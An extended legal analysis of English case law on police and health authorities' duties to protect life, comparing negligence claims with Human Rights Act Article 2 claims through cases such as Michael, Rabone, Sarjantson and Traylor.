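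In the House of Lords, Lord Hope asked who was to judge whether evidence was apparently credible or a threat imminent. He wanted to leave that to the officer on the spot, who might otherwise act on an unconvincing complaint for fear that a judge would later disagree. Lord Phillips could not see how to limit the principle. He asked what would happen if the warning came from someone other than the victim, or if the threat was specific but not imminent, and why the principle should cover injury but not damage to property. He rejected it "reluctantly", and thought Parliament better placed than the courts to settle the matter.

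Lord Hope's objection is hard to reconcile with the other half of the judgment, *Van Colle*, in which the same judges decided after the event whether a detective should have recognised a real and immediate risk. Lord Bingham answered that a professional makes the first assessment and a judge reviews it if somebody complains, as in any other negligence case. He also doubted that the Brighton police had dismissed the threats as incredible, since they had taken the trouble to trace the calls.

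The prediction about defensive policing may be right, but Brennan points out that the judges offered no evidence for it. Doctors can be sued for negligence even though the same supposed pressure applies to them. Brennan also objected to Lord Carswell's comment that officers may suspect "a degree of hysteria or exaggeration" in domestic disputes. Under-reporting is better documented than exaggeration. In the 1996 British Crime Survey, only 17 per cent of people who had suffered domestic violence in the previous year had reported it to the police.

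Lord Brown's argument about where to draw the line is stronger. To create a duty that protects one deserving claimant, a court has to define a class of cases, and people with weaker claims in that class will then rely on the same duty.

### Lord Brown's "irresistible" claim

At paragraph 135 Lord Brown said that Mr Smith's apparently strong case might well have satisfied the Osman test and made a Human Rights Act claim "irresistible". He had just called that test stringent, so the remark is useful evidence of what he thought would meet it: repeated and explicit death threats, a known sender with a known address, and a victim who kept going back to the police in the fortnight before the attack.

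Lord Brown made the remark only in passing, though, and Lord Bingham and Lord Hope expressly declined to say whether a Convention claim would have succeeded. Lord Brown also recalled that he had found the facts of *Osman* very strong when he sat on that case in the Court of Appeal in 1992, and the Osmans went on to lose their Article 2 claim in Strasbourg. His remark helps a claimant who can prove that officials had a clear warning, but it gives little help on the level of risk, because he did not say how likely the attack had to be.

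### The two claims compared

Lord Brown used the differences between the two kinds of claim to argue that the courts should keep them separate.

| | Negligence | Human Rights Act claim under Article 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To compensate people for their losses | To uphold minimum standards and vindicate the right to life |
| Threshold | The authority must owe the claimant a duty of care, and it generally owes none to protect people from others | The authority knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to life |
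| Causation | Proper action would probably have prevented the harm | The victim lost a substantial chance of avoiding the harm |
| Time limit | Usually three years for injury or death | One year, which a court can extend |
| Damages | Full compensation for proven loss | Only if necessary for just satisfaction |

Lord Phillips described the Osman test as much more stringent than the ordinary standard of reasonable care. If the police had owed Mr Smith a duty of care, his case would have been easier to prove and he could have recovered much higher damages. Negligence is the harder route only because there is usually no duty of care.

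The two causation rules could produce different results if, for example, arresting Jeffrey on 2 March would have given Mr Smith a 40 per cent chance of escaping the attack. He would lose in negligence, because the attack would probably have happened anyway. He could win under the Convention, because 40 per cent looks like a substantial chance, though Lord Brown put no figure on "substantial".

This chance is different from the risk to life that triggers the operational duty. A court first considers how likely the death was, then how much the missing precaution would have helped. The 5 to 20 per cent that the Supreme Court considered in 2012 was a risk of death. A claimant who relies on a risk of that size must still show that the authority could have done something useful about it, but need not show that it would probably have worked. This matters for complaints about weak regulation, because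 it is hard to prove that one more inspection or licensing condition would have prevented a disaster.

### From police policy to a general rule: Michael

In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2015), the UK Supreme Court reconsidered the negligence rule after a woman died while waiting for the police. Ms Michael rang 999 from her home in South Wales at 2.29 a.m. on 5 August 2009. She said her former partner had found her with another man, bitten her ear, driven off with the man and promised to come back and hit her. Later in the call she said he was going to kill her, but the call handler apparently did not hear this.

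A phone mast across the county border had routed the call to Gwent Police, who graded it as needing a response within about five minutes. When the handler passed it to South Wales Police, she mentioned the threat to hit Ms Michael but not the threat to kill her, and South Wales graded it as needing a response within 60 minutes. About 15 minutes after the first call, Ms Michael rang again and screamed. Officers went straight there and found that he had stabbed her to death.

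In *Michael v South Wales Police*, the court held by five votes to two that the police had owed Ms Michael no duty of care. Lord Toulson, for the majority, relied less on the special problems of policing than on the general law of omissions. People must take care not to harm others, but they are not ordinarily liable for failing to prevent harm caused by someone else. He thought the same applied to public authorities, even those Parliament had set up to protect people. According to Lee (2015), he regretted that Lord Keith had used the word "immunity" in *Hill*, because it had led people, including the Strasbourg judges, to misunderstand the rule.

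The change of reasoning makes the rule harder to challenge. Research showing that liability does not make the police defensive might have helped a claimant after *Smith*, but it would not be enough after *Michael*, because a private citizen who stood by would not be liable either. In *Robinson* (2018) the Supreme Court confirmed that courts should not reopen established rules by asking in each case whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable.

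The law recognises exceptions. An authority may owe a duty if it created the danger, assumed responsibility for the person's safety, stopped someone else from protecting them, or had special control over the source of the danger. Ms Michael's family argued that the police had assumed responsibility for her during her call. The court disagreed because the handler had promised only to pass the call on, and had asked her to keep her phone free but had not told her to stay in the house.

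### Tindall and Woodcock

The Supreme Court's latest decision on the rule is *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). In March 2014 a driver, Mr Kendall, skidded on black ice, rolled his car into a ditch and began flagging down other drivers to warn them. The police arrived, put up a "police slow" sign and cleared the debris. They then took the sign away and left without doing anything about the ice. About 20 minutes later another car skidded there and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing both drivers.

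On those assumed facts, all five justices rejected the claim by Mr Tindall's widow. The police had failed to make the road safer but had not made it more dangerous. The court accepted for the first time that an authority can be liable if it ought to realise that its intervention may stop someone else's warning or rescue attempt. That did not help Mrs Tindall, because the officers had no reason to know that Mr Kendall had been warning people.

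Three months later, in *Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police v Esengul Woodcock* (Holroyde, Stuart-Smith and Baker, 2025), the Court of Appeal applied *Tindall* to a case much like *Smith*. Ms Woodcock's former partner had repeatedly threatened to kill her. At 7.32 one morning a neighbour told the police that the man was lurking outside her house and seemed about to attack her, and that she would leave for work at about 7.45. The police sent officers but did not ring her. When she went out to her car, he stabbed her repeatedly. A sergeant arrived at 7.46.

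A High Court judge held that the police had a duty to warn her, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The UK Supreme Court's *Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police (Respondent) v Woodcock (Appellant)* (2025) records that the justices refused permission for a further appeal because the appeal raised no arguable point of law. The refusal is not a precedent, but it suggests that the justices consider the law largely settled.

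### Why claimants turn to Article 2

In the Court of Appeal in *Tindall*, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith wrote that an authority does not owe a duty of care merely because it knows of a danger and has the power to deal with it. Under the Osman test, a claimant mostly needs to show that knowledge and power, provided the risk to life is real and immediate. A ministry that knew a company's AI system was dangerous and did nothing would ordinarily not be liable in negligence, because it had neither built the system nor promised anyone protection, but it could still face a claim under Article 2.

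In *Michael*, the family's negligence claim failed without a trial, but all the justices let their Article 2 claim go to trial because what the call handler should have understood from the first call was a question of fact.

The judges partly intended this division between negligence law and the Human Rights Act. The majority in *Michael* thought negligence law did not need to expand because victims could rely on the Act, and Lord Brown had made the same point in *Smith*. He added that the answer might have been different if the *Osman* case law had developed before the Act came into force. If Parliament repealed the Act, claimants would have a reason to ask the courts to reconsider, though they would still have to overcome the general rule on omissions.

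Article 2 covers only some of the claims that negligence law excludes. It does not protect property, and it did not help Mr Smith, who had missed the time limit. After 2008 he could seek compensation only from the state's criminal injuries scheme, whose fixed payments Lord Brown described as "far short of common law damages".

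## Rabone: a 5 to 20 per cent risk of suicide held real and immediate

Negligence law also offers little to parents whose adult child dies because of a hospital's mistake. The child's estate can claim for its own losses, but parents can claim damages for bereavement only if the child was under 18. Melanie Rabone was 24 when she died. Her parents, Richard and Gillian Rabone, therefore sued under the Human Rights Act. They lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal, but the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously for them in *Rabone and another v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2012).

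### The home leave

Melanie had suffered from depression since 2000. On 4 March 2005 she tried to kill herself and went into Stepping Hill Hospital in Stockport, where a consultant psychiatrist, Dr Meagher, diagnosed a severe episode of a recurrent depressive disorder. She seemed to recover, left after two weeks and went to Egypt with her family. On 31 March she harmed herself. Dr Meagher advised readmitting her, but the ward had no bed. On 11 April she made another serious suicide attempt, and the hospital readmitted her.

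Melanie was an informal patient, meaning she had agreed to come in and was not detained under the Mental Health Act 1983. But the admitting doctor noted a high risk of suicide and wrote that staff should assess her for detention if she tried to leave. Nurses checked on her every 15 minutes. On 13 April her father told a nurse that he was gravely concerned and did not want her sent home too soon. He rang again on 18 April to say she was not improving.

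The nursing notes recorded that Melanie's mood was lifting. Dr Meagher, who had been away, saw her with her mother on the afternoon of 19 April. Melanie asked to go home for up to a week. Mrs Rabone worried that she would not be able to keep an eye on her. Dr Meagher thought Melanie had to take responsibility for her own actions, and after she agreed not to harm herself, he allowed her two days and nights of leave. She spent most of the next day with her mother, said in the late afternoon that she was going to see a friend, and killed herself some time after five o'clock.

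The NHS trust settled the estate's negligence claim for £7,500 in 2008. The following year the trust's own expert, Dr Caplan, concluded that a reasonable psychiatrist would not have granted the leave without a support plan. The trust then admitted negligence and apologised, but still denied breaching Article 2.

| Court | Did the trust owe an operational duty? | Was the risk real and immediate? | Was there a breach? |
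|---|---|---|---|
| High Court, 2009 | No | Real but not immediate | No |
| Court of Appeal, 2010 | No | Yes | There would have been, if the duty had applied |
| Supreme Court, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the High Court the parents also argued that the trust had no proper system for assessing risk, a complaint under the framework duty. The trust had a 75-page policy that required an assessment before any leave, but staff were still using older forms and nobody had documented an assessment on 19 April. Mr Justice Simon (2009), in *Rabone & Anor v Pennine Care NHS Trust*, thought this was far from having no system. In his view the staff had applied the system badly, and Dr Meagher's misjudgement was the main cause of the death. He was not satisfied that a better system would have led anyone to refuse the leave. The Supreme Court did not have to consider this part of the claim. The High Court's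 ruling shows that a written policy can help protect an authority from a framework claim, even when its staff have not followed it.

### When the operational duty applies

Lord Dyson wrote at paragraph 21 of the leading judgment that a real and immediate risk to life is necessary but not sufficient for the operational duty to arise. He relied on *Powell v United Kingdom* (2000), a case brought by the parents of a ten-year-old boy who died after doctors misdiagnosed him. The Strasbourg court held that if a state has made adequate provision for high professional standards and the protection of patients, a doctor's error of judgment does not by itself breach Article 2.

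The House of Lords considered how this applied to psychiatric patients in *Savage v South Essex Partnership NHS Foundation Trust* (2008). Carol Savage took her own life in 2004 after running away from Runwell Hospital, where she was detained, according to the New Law Journal's *Lords unanimous on right to life* (2009). Her daughter Anna sued. The trust argued that it could be liable only if it had been grossly negligent. All five Law Lords rejected that argument, The Independent's *Daughter wins legal battle over mother's suicide* reports.

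Lord Rodger said in *Savage* that a hospital must employ competent staff, train them well and adopt systems of work that protect patients' lives. If it does all this and a nurse negligently leaves his post, giving a patient the opportunity to kill himself, the hospital is liable in negligence but has not breached Article 2. But if staff know or should know of a real and immediate risk that a particular patient will kill himself, they must do everything that can reasonably be expected of them to prevent it. Lady Hale expressly left open whether staff owed the same duty to patients who had not been detained.

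A few months later the Lords decided *Mitchell v Glasgow City Council* (2009), a case about two neighbouring council tenants. Nearly Legal's *North of the border* (2009) describes how one of them, Mr Drummond, attacked the other, Mr Mitchell, with a stick or iron bar in July 2001. Mr Mitchell died ten days later. Mr Drummond had threatened to kill him before, and the council had just called Mr Drummond to a meeting and warned him that he might be evicted. Inner Temple Library's *Mitchell and Another v Glasgow City Council* (2009) records that the Lords held the council had no duty to warn Mr Mitchell about the meeting. Lord Rodger listed the people for whose safety the state assumes responsibility: those it takes into custody, imprisons, detains under mental health law or conscripts. Unlike council tenants, these people are all in the state's care.

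In *Rabone*, Lord Dyson could not find a Strasbourg decision that set out when the duty exists, so he looked for what the decided cases had in common (paragraphs 22 to 25). The clearest factor was that the state had assumed responsibility for the person, including by controlling them, and detention was the standard example. He also gave weight to the victim's vulnerability, which can be enough even when the state has no control over the victim. For instance, a local authority that knows a child is at risk of abuse must use its powers to protect the child, even if it has never taken the child into care. Finally, he asked whether the risk was ordinary or exceptional for people in that position. When a Bulgarian soldier died in a parachute exercise, his family lost in Strasbourg because soldiers must expect the dangers of normal training. The Strasbourg court contrasted those dangers with specific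 threats to life from violent crime or from "man-made or natural hazards".

Lord Dyson also identified a group of cases about dangers for which the state is in some way responsible, such as the methane explosion at the Turkish rubbish tip. He did not turn any of these factors into a test, and warned that they are not a sure guide to new situations. He also observed that the Strasbourg court had tended to expand the duty. Lord Mance said the judges in *Osman* had been over-optimistic in calling the circumstances in which the duty arises "well-defined".

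At paragraphs 96 to 99, Lady Hale considered whether the duty might apply more widely. In 2010 the Strasbourg court had said that positive obligations under Article 2 can arise in the context of any activity, public or not, in which the right to life may be at stake. If those words mean what they seem to, the duty applies wherever officials know of a real and immediate risk to a particular person, and the only remaining question is what they could reasonably have done. She thought Strasbourg might have gone that far for dangers created by the state's own activities. But she did not need to decide, and she doubted that the principle could extend to suicide, since people capable of choosing freely may choose to die. Her example was someone who announces she is travelling to Switzerland for an assisted death.

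### Why an informal patient qualified

The trust said Melanie's case resembled *Powell*, because she was free to refuse treatment and leave, as any surgical patient is. The lower courts agreed. Mr Justice Simon thought the important factor in the earlier cases was the state's use of coercive powers, which it had not used on Melanie. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Jackson could not distinguish a suicidal patient from someone having heart surgery, who may be in just as much danger. He thought hospitals and families needed a clear rule, and that the remedy for both patients was an action in negligence.

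Lord Dyson thought the difference between Melanie and a detained patient was "one of form, not substance". The hospital had admitted her because she was a suicide risk. It had powers to stop her leaving and should have used them if necessary. The trial judge found that she would have stayed if the hospital had refused her leave. Lord Dyson cited research suggesting that about half of voluntary psychiatric patients feel coerced into going to hospital. A surgical patient differs because she has weighed the risk and consented to it, whereas Melanie's illness probably impaired her ability to decide rationally whether to live. Lady Hale added that if staff knew a criminal was threatening a surgical patient, they would owe that patient the duty too.

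The weak point in this reasoning is that many patients fit neither description. Szmukler, Richardson and Owen (2013), in *'Rabone' and four unresolved problems in mental health law*, point out that many people on general wards cannot give informed consent, often because of dementia or delirium, and that staff may lawfully restrain them. These patients are vulnerable and under the hospital's control, so it is hard to see why the duty should not extend to them. Conversely, some psychiatric patients can make their own decisions, and nobody assessed whether Melanie could on the day she went home. The objection suggests that judges will keep redrawing the boundary of the duty as they compare each new claimant with the people it already protects, though it does not show that the court was wrong about Melanie.

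### What "real" means

Dr Britto, the parents' expert psychiatrist, put the risk of suicide at about 70 per cent. Dr Caplan, the trust's expert psychiatrist, put it at about 5 per cent on 19 April once Melanie had left the hospital, rising to 10 per cent on the 20th, the day she died, and 20 per cent on the 21st. Neither the High Court nor the Supreme Court explained whether Dr Caplan's figures were separate daily risks or a running total. The chance that she would kill herself at some point in the three days was about 32 per cent if they were separate, or 20 per cent if they were a running total.

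Mr Justice Simon found Dr Caplan the more persuasive witness but did not think percentages helped, because the experts were trying to predict a voluntary act and not the course of an illness. He described the risk as "low to moderate (but nevertheless, significant)", and would have called it significant on either expert's figures. Lord Dyson treated the judge as having accepted the figures of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, which is a little more definite than what the judge wrote.

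The trust's barrister, Monica Carss-Frisk, argued in the Supreme Court that a real risk requires a "likelihood or fairly high degree of risk", and pointed out that judges had often called the threshold high. Lord Dyson found no support for her test in the Strasbourg cases. He accepted that a breach of the operational duty is harder to prove than negligence, for which a foreseeable risk is enough. But he wrote at paragraph 37 that calling the test high or stringent "does not shed light on the meaning" of "real and immediate".

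At paragraph 38 Lord Dyson held that the risk to Melanie was real because it was "a substantial or significant risk and not a remote or fanciful one". He relied on Dr Caplan's evidence and on both experts' agreement that any ordinarily competent psychiatrist would have thought she needed protection from suicide. He reasoned that the risk must have been real enough for a psychiatrist to think so. An official who faces a similar claim can therefore expect the court to ask what competent people in the field thought should be done, as well as how probable they thought the harm was.

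Lord Dyson's definition leaves a gap between fanciful and substantial risks. A one in 200 chance of death is hardly fanciful, but many people would not call it substantial. Melanie's risk was clearly substantial on the evidence the court accepted, so he did not need to say where in that gap the line falls. He did not make 5 per cent a minimum. He also did not have to consider whether a smaller chance of death might count as substantial if it threatened a great many people at once.

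### Whether anyone can estimate such a risk

Several psychiatrists thought the figures before the court were far too high. In *Hindsight bias and the overestimation of suicide risk in expert testimony*, Large, Ryan and Callaghan (2012) calculated from a review of research on suicides among psychiatric in-patients that even a high-risk patient probably has no more than a 1.2 per cent chance of dying by suicide during an admission. Melanie's admission lasted about ten days, so they put her risk on any one day at roughly 0.12 per cent. The experts' estimates were 40 to 600 times that. They thought the most likely explanation was hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened.

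Szmukler and colleagues reached a similar result from national figures. In 2009, 84 in-patients in England died by suicide in about 120,000 admissions. Szmukler's team estimated a rate of about 1 in 285 among patients admitted mainly to prevent suicide. Many of those patients would have had earlier attempts and worried relatives, as Melanie did, and the death of any one of them would have looked predictable. When suicide is this rare, most patients whom doctors judge high-risk will survive.

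In *From Rabone to reality*, Salter (2012) thought that the gap between 20 and 70 per cent might show that the numbers were meaningless. He expected the decision to lead doctors to detain more depressed patients against their will, in wards that might not make them safer.

The criticism is strong, but the 0.12 per cent is not a reliable figure for Melanie either. It spreads the risk evenly over ten days, whereas the experts in the case agreed that one of the most dangerous times for a patient like her is within a week or so of starting to recover. The average also comes largely from patients on the ward, where staff can watch them, while Melanie was going home without a care plan. These differences might well multiply the risk several times, but they would have to multiply it about 40 times to reach even Dr Caplan's lowest figure, which is hard to believe.

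The trust breached its duty by agreeing to Melanie's leave, and the trial judge found that she would have accepted a refusal. Large and colleagues also wrote that the breach lay in the failure to detain her against her will, which misreads the decision.

Szmukler and colleagues asked whether the court would still have found a real and immediate risk if the experts had put it at 1 in 285, or even 1 in 100. Lord Dyson's two reasons lead to different answers. A risk of 1 in 285 is not obviously substantial, but competent psychiatrists would presumably still have wanted to protect her, since they admit patients for that purpose every day, and his reasoning would then suggest that the risk was real. If the critics are right about the numbers, either the threshold is a good deal lower than 5 per cent or most suicidal patients never reach it. Whoever is right, a later court will take from *Rabone*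 that a risk of the size the justices accepted is enough.

Courts have continued to treat these assessments as matters of judgement. *Moderate Risk, Catastrophic Harm* (Ryan, 2026) discusses *Ridge v Dorset Healthcare*, a 2026 negligence case about a man who survived a suicide attempt with severe injuries. His psychiatrist had rated the danger as moderate. The High Court accepted that such ratings are partly subjective and that other psychiatrists might reasonably have rated the danger higher, but held that the rating was not negligent. *Ridge* was not an Article 2 case, but any claimant whose evidence is one expert's estimate of an event that seldom or never happens would face the same difficulty.

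### What "immediate" means

Mr Justice Simon held that the risk to Melanie was real but not immediate, without explaining why. In the Supreme Court, Carss-Frisk defended his conclusion by arguing that "immediate" means "imminent", a word she took from Lord Hope's opinion in *Van Colle*.

Lord Dyson rejected this at paragraph 39. He was wary of replacing an ordinary word with other words, but thought that Lord Carswell's phrase from *Officer L*, "present and continuing", captured its essence. He explained that "immediate" is meant to focus on a risk that exists at the time of the alleged breach and to exclude one that "will arise at some time in the future". The charity JUSTICE's *Rabone & Anor v Pennine Care NHS Foundation* likewise summarises the result as meaning that an immediate risk need not be imminent. JUSTICE had intervened in the case with three other organisations.

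Lord Dyson found support in two Strasbourg decisions. In *Opuz v Turkey*, the court treated a continuing threat to the victims as an immediate one. In *Renolde v France*, a prisoner with a psychotic disorder killed himself 18 days after an earlier attempt. In between, his behaviour remained worrying and his condition varied from day to day, but he did not harm himself again. The claim still succeeded, and Lord Dyson concluded that the risk does not have to be apparent just before the death.

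Applying this to Melanie, he held at paragraph 41 that there was a real risk that she would take her life during the two days of leave. The risk was present and continuing, and therefore immediate, because it existed when she left the hospital and continued and grew while she was at home.

The definition separates the timing of the risk from the timing of the death. A patient can be at immediate risk today even if nobody can say when, or whether, she will die. The claimant must prove that the danger already existed when the authority failed to act. This is easy enough where a suicidal patient is about to go home, but harder where the danger depends on something that has not happened yet. Melanie's case depended to a small extent on a later event, because Dr Caplan's 5 per cent described her position after she had left the ward, and Dr Meagher made his decision a few hours earlier. Lord Dyson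 did not regard that as a difficulty. Melanie was already ill, and the leave removed the protection against her illness.

*Rabone* does not settle how long a risk can continue and still be immediate. The period at issue was two days. Lord Dyson gave no period for the threats in *Opuz*, and the longest interval in the other cases he discussed at this point was 18 days. His definition sets no limit, but he was not considering a danger that might take years to cause a death. A court could decide that such a danger is one that "will arise at some time in the future" and so is not immediate.

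### What the hospital should have done

The trust argued that Dr Meagher had a wider margin of discretion under Article 2 than under the law of negligence, so its admission of negligence did not settle the Article 2 claim. Carss-Frisk said Dr Meagher was entitled to let Melanie go home because the risk was as low as 5 to 20 per cent.

Lord Dyson replied at paragraph 43 that the standard is reasonableness, as Lord Carswell had said in *Officer L*. In this case the court also had to consider Melanie's autonomy, because keeping a patient in hospital restricts her freedom and may set back her recovery. But both sides accepted that no reasonable psychiatrist would have granted the leave, and he thought no margin of discretion applied in such a case. The Court of Appeal had already observed that refusing leave was a simple and obvious precaution.

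The other justices did not entirely agree on how close the standard is to negligence. Lord Mance thought that, once the duty exists in this context, simple negligence in identifying the risk or guarding against it appears to be enough for a breach. Lady Hale was more cautious, writing at paragraph 107 that it may not always be enough to show that no reasonable psychiatrist would have taken the decision. She also relied on the lack of a proper risk assessment and of any proper plan for Melanie's care at home, and weighed "the nature and degree of the risk" against the comparative ease of protecting her.

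The trust's concessions made breach unusually easy to establish. Its own expert thought the leave was indefensible, and refusing it would have required no extra resources or new powers. An authority that chose between several defensible options would have a much stronger defence, even if the risk to life was just as great.

The parents also won on the procedural issues. The justices held that they were victims in their own right, and that the estate's settlement did not end their claim because it had paid them nothing for their bereavement. The parents had started proceedings almost four months after the one-year limit, partly because the trust had told them to wait for an internal investigation that took 18 months. Lord Dyson extended the time, mainly because they had a good claim. He called the trust's breach a bad one, but the parents were awarded only £5,000 each. Strasbourg's awards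 in comparable cases had ranged from €5,000 to €60,000, and Lord Dyson suggested that the parents might have got more if they had appealed on the amount.

### Deciding a point before Strasbourg

No Strasbourg decision cited to the justices had applied the operational duty to an informal psychiatric patient. Lady Hale noted that none had concerned a detained psychiatric patient either, so the Lords in *Savage* had also acted without an exact precedent.

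Lord Brown explained at paragraphs 111 to 114 why this did not prevent the court from finding a breach. Lord Bingham had said in *Ullah* (2004) that only Strasbourg can give a definitive interpretation of the Convention, but Lord Brown thought it would be "absurd" to conclude that a UK court must wait for a ruling on every point. He read *Ullah* as a warning to UK judges who are reluctant to find against a public authority. They should do so only if Strasbourg case law clearly requires it, because the authority, unlike an individual, cannot go to Strasbourg to correct a mistake. Judges who are content to find against the authority should do so even without a ruling on the point, if the conclusion flows naturally from existing decisions.

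He also said that a UK court should not extend a Convention right beyond what Strasbourg has recognised or could reasonably be taken to envisage, and that a court wanting to be more generous must develop the common law instead. Sjøvoll (2012), in *Case Comment*, welcomed this as a more pragmatic way of using the Convention in UK courts. In *Fernandes de Oliveira v Portugal* (2019), Strasbourg's Grand Chamber accepted that the duty can protect voluntary psychiatric patients, as the justices had predicted.

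Lord Brown's approach helps a claimant whose situation is new but closely resembles one Strasbourg has already ruled on. The justices could describe Melanie's position as almost identical to a detained patient's. A judge would find it harder to say that liability follows naturally if the nearest precedent concerned a very different kind of danger.

### Did Rabone lower the threshold?

The UK Human Rights Blog said at the time that the decision had "relaxed the test" for a real and immediate threat. It called the high threshold a judicial mantra and welcomed the change, because an overly strict test would have made the duty more hypothetical than real. It added that lawyers in ordinary civil cases often call a risk real if it is not remote or fanciful, which is a low threshold.

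Lord Dyson did not present his judgment as a change in the law. He did not depart from *Officer L* or *Van Colle*, he took his definition of "immediate" from Lord Carswell, and he accepted that the operational duty is harder to breach than the duty of care in negligence. Lady Hale repeated the phrases the Lords had approved in *Officer L*, "objectively verified" and "present and continuing", and thought the facts satisfied them. The Court of Appeal's decision is perhaps better evidence that the threshold had not changed. Its three judges had to follow House of Lords rulings and so could not lower the threshold, and they did not want to extend the duty to informal patients at all. Yet in 2010 they found that the risk to Melanie was both real and immediate.

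Very few people have a 5 per cent chance of dying before the next morning, so a test set at that level would still be a high one. Lord Carswell and Lord Brown had said that the test was demanding, but they never said that death had to be likely. Lord Bingham thought that the chance of Brougham carrying out his October threat to Giles Van Colle could reasonably have seemed remote, and a remote risk also fails under Lord Dyson's definition.

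The better view is that *Rabone* explained the existing words. It still made claims easier to win in practice, because an authority can no longer defend itself by arguing that the death was unlikely or not about to happen. The trust had relied on both arguments, and one of them had persuaded the trial judge.

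## How later UK courts have applied Rabone

In *Rabone*, the Supreme Court explained "real" and "immediate" in a case where the rest of the claim was unusually easy to prove. Later claimants have had facts that made their claims harder to prove. Judges have mostly read the two words as Lord Dyson did, and sometimes more generously, but none of the later decisions described here ended with a finding that an authority had breached the operational duty.

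### Sarjantson: victims the police could not name

At about 1.11 a.m. on 9 September 2006, a man in Grimsby rang 999 to say that a gang was smashing the windows of a house with baseball bats. He said they were looking for Liam Vick and had already beaten him that night. Two more people rang within about three minutes. Police Law Blog quotes the calls at length. About seven minutes after the first calls, the police heard that the gang had attacked "Chris", who was Mr Sarjantson. Humberside Police took 11 minutes to send anyone and 26 minutes to arrive, against a target of 15. Mr Sarjantson suffered a serious head injury that damaged his memory.

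Mr Sarjantson and his partner sued under the Human Rights Act. The county court struck the claim out because it considered that the police owed no duty until a caller had identified Mr Sarjantson, and by then they could not have reached him in time. The Court of Appeal reinstated the claim in *Sarjantson v Chief Constable of Humberside Police* (2013). Lord Dyson called the county court's distinction "arbitrary and unprincipled". The police knew there were people near the gang and where to find them. He held that the duty can arise if the police know, or ought to know, that there are victims, whoever they are. *Osman* refers to an "identified individual or individuals" only because the Osmans were identified. WLR Daily's *Sarjantson and another v Chief Constable of Humberside Police* (2013) also records the holding that the duty can arise even after the violence has begun.

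The rule against hindsight usually protects authorities, but here it helped the claimants. When the first call came in, nobody could know whether officers would arrive in time, so the police had good reason to respond quickly. Lord Dyson held that the police could be liable even if a prompt response would have made no difference, although the claimants might then get no damages.

The people at risk in *Sarjantson* were all in or near one street, so the decision does not establish that the duty can cover a whole town or country. It was also an appeal against a strike-out, and the claimants still had to prove a breach at trial. Police lawyers were still worried, and Police Law Blog's *Article 2 claims* asked whether the courts were allowing damages for operational failures "via the back door", when negligence law generally excludes them.

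### Traylor: an immediate risk eight months before the attack

Marc Traylor, who lived in Kent with his wife Nicole and their daughters, had paranoid schizophrenia and believed that his wife was having an affair. In 1999 he had threatened her with a shotgun. After being detained twice, he was taking an antipsychotic drug by monthly injection, so his doctors could be certain he was getting it. He went home in June 2013 under a community treatment order, which required him to attend for medication and allowed doctors to recall him to hospital. In a risk assessment that year, the NHS trust noted "a risk of death for Mrs Traylor" and described the danger to her as high if he became ill at home.

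In June 2014 a new consultant, Dr Pisaca, agreed to replace the injections with tablets, and the trust then ended the order. Mr Traylor stopped taking the tablets and lied to his wife and the staff who visited him about it for about seven months. On 9 February 2015 he stabbed his teenage daughter Kitanna several times, and armed police shot him. Both survived. He sued the trust in negligence, and Kitanna sued it under the Human Rights Act.

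In *Marc Traylor v Kent and Medway NHS Social Care Partnership Trust* (2022), Mr Justice Johnson dismissed both claims after a trial but found that the risk had been real and immediate. The trust accepted that Dr Pisaca had known the full medical history, so knowledge was not in dispute. Its barrister argued that five things had to go wrong before anyone got hurt: Mr Traylor had to stop taking his tablets, lie about it, escape detection, relapse, and then become violent towards Kitanna. The judge agreed with this analysis, and with expert evidence that a reasonable psychiatrist would probably not have predicted what happened. But he accepted the argument of Kitanna's barrister that a risk is real if it is "not fanciful", and he thought each of the first four steps was a real and foreseeable concern.

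That is a lower standard than Lord Dyson's "substantial or significant" risk, and assessing the steps separately lowers it further, because each step can be quite likely while the whole sequence is unlikely. The agreed evidence put the chance of relapse without medication at about 80 per cent. If each of the other four steps had an even chance of following the one before, the chance of the whole sequence was 5 per cent, the lowest figure in *Rabone*. If each had one chance in three, it was about 1 per cent. The judge did not make this calculation or put any figure on the overall risk.

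The trust relied on Lord Dyson's remark that "immediate" excludes a risk that "will arise at some time in the future". The judge replied that a risk can be present and continuing long before it causes harm. His example was a police officer who receives clear and reliable intelligence that a terrorist will set off a bomb in a crowded place in three months, and does nothing. The risk exists when the officer fails to act. Mr Traylor was not likely to become violent for weeks or months, but the change to tablets created the risk at once, and there might be no later chance to prevent the harm.

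The bomb example is easier than the case itself because the officer knows an attack is coming. Still, *Traylor* is the clearest decision that "immediate" sets no short time limit, and the people in the judge's imaginary crowd are all strangers to the police. In Kitanna's case, the trust's assessment had identified a danger to her mother's life but only psychological harm to the children. The judge relied on *Sarjantson* and held that this was enough, since Kitanna lived in the same house and her father was on record as threatening to kill the children.

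Kitanna's claim failed because Johnson found that the trust had taken reasonable steps. It had arranged regular visits, agreed a plan for spotting a relapse and asked Mrs Traylor to watch for signs of one. Dr Pisaca had advised Mr Traylor to stay on the injections, but he had the mental capacity to refuse them, and nobody suggested that the trust could lawfully have detained him. The treatment order could not have made him take tablets either. Even if Johnson had found a breach, he would have compensated Kitanna for her physical injuries only if she proved that the breach caused them. That looks stricter than Lord Brown's view in *Van Colle* that losing a substantial chance of avoiding the harm is generally enough.

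Because the claim failed on the question of reasonable steps, the judge's findings on "real" and "immediate" were not essential to the result. A later judge could follow them but would not have to.

### What courts decide in inquest cases

Most of the other important decisions since 2012 come from inquests, in which a coroner, sometimes with a jury, investigates a death. An inquest establishes who died, and when, where and how. It cannot decide whether anyone is liable in civil law. "How" normally means "by what means". If the state may have breached Article 2, "how" also means "in what circumstances", and the jury can record, for instance, that a prisoner killed himself partly because staff did not recognise the risk.

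Families also have a financial reason to argue that Article 2 applies. Legal aid is not generally available for inquests, but a family may get it for an Article 2 inquest. Burnett, Davies and Baker (2022) note in *Jessica Morahan, R (on the application of) v His Majesty's Assistant Coroner* that the family's barrister openly acknowledged that this is why lawyers contest the point so often.

At the start of an inquest, the coroner only has to ask whether a breach of Article 2 is arguable. UK Inquest Law Blog's *'Island-hopping in a sea of evidence'* describes this as a low threshold that requires only a credible suggestion of a breach. After hearing the evidence, the coroner must decide whether it is sufficient for a jury safely to make a particular finding. A claimant for damages has to go further and prove the breach on the balance of probabilities.

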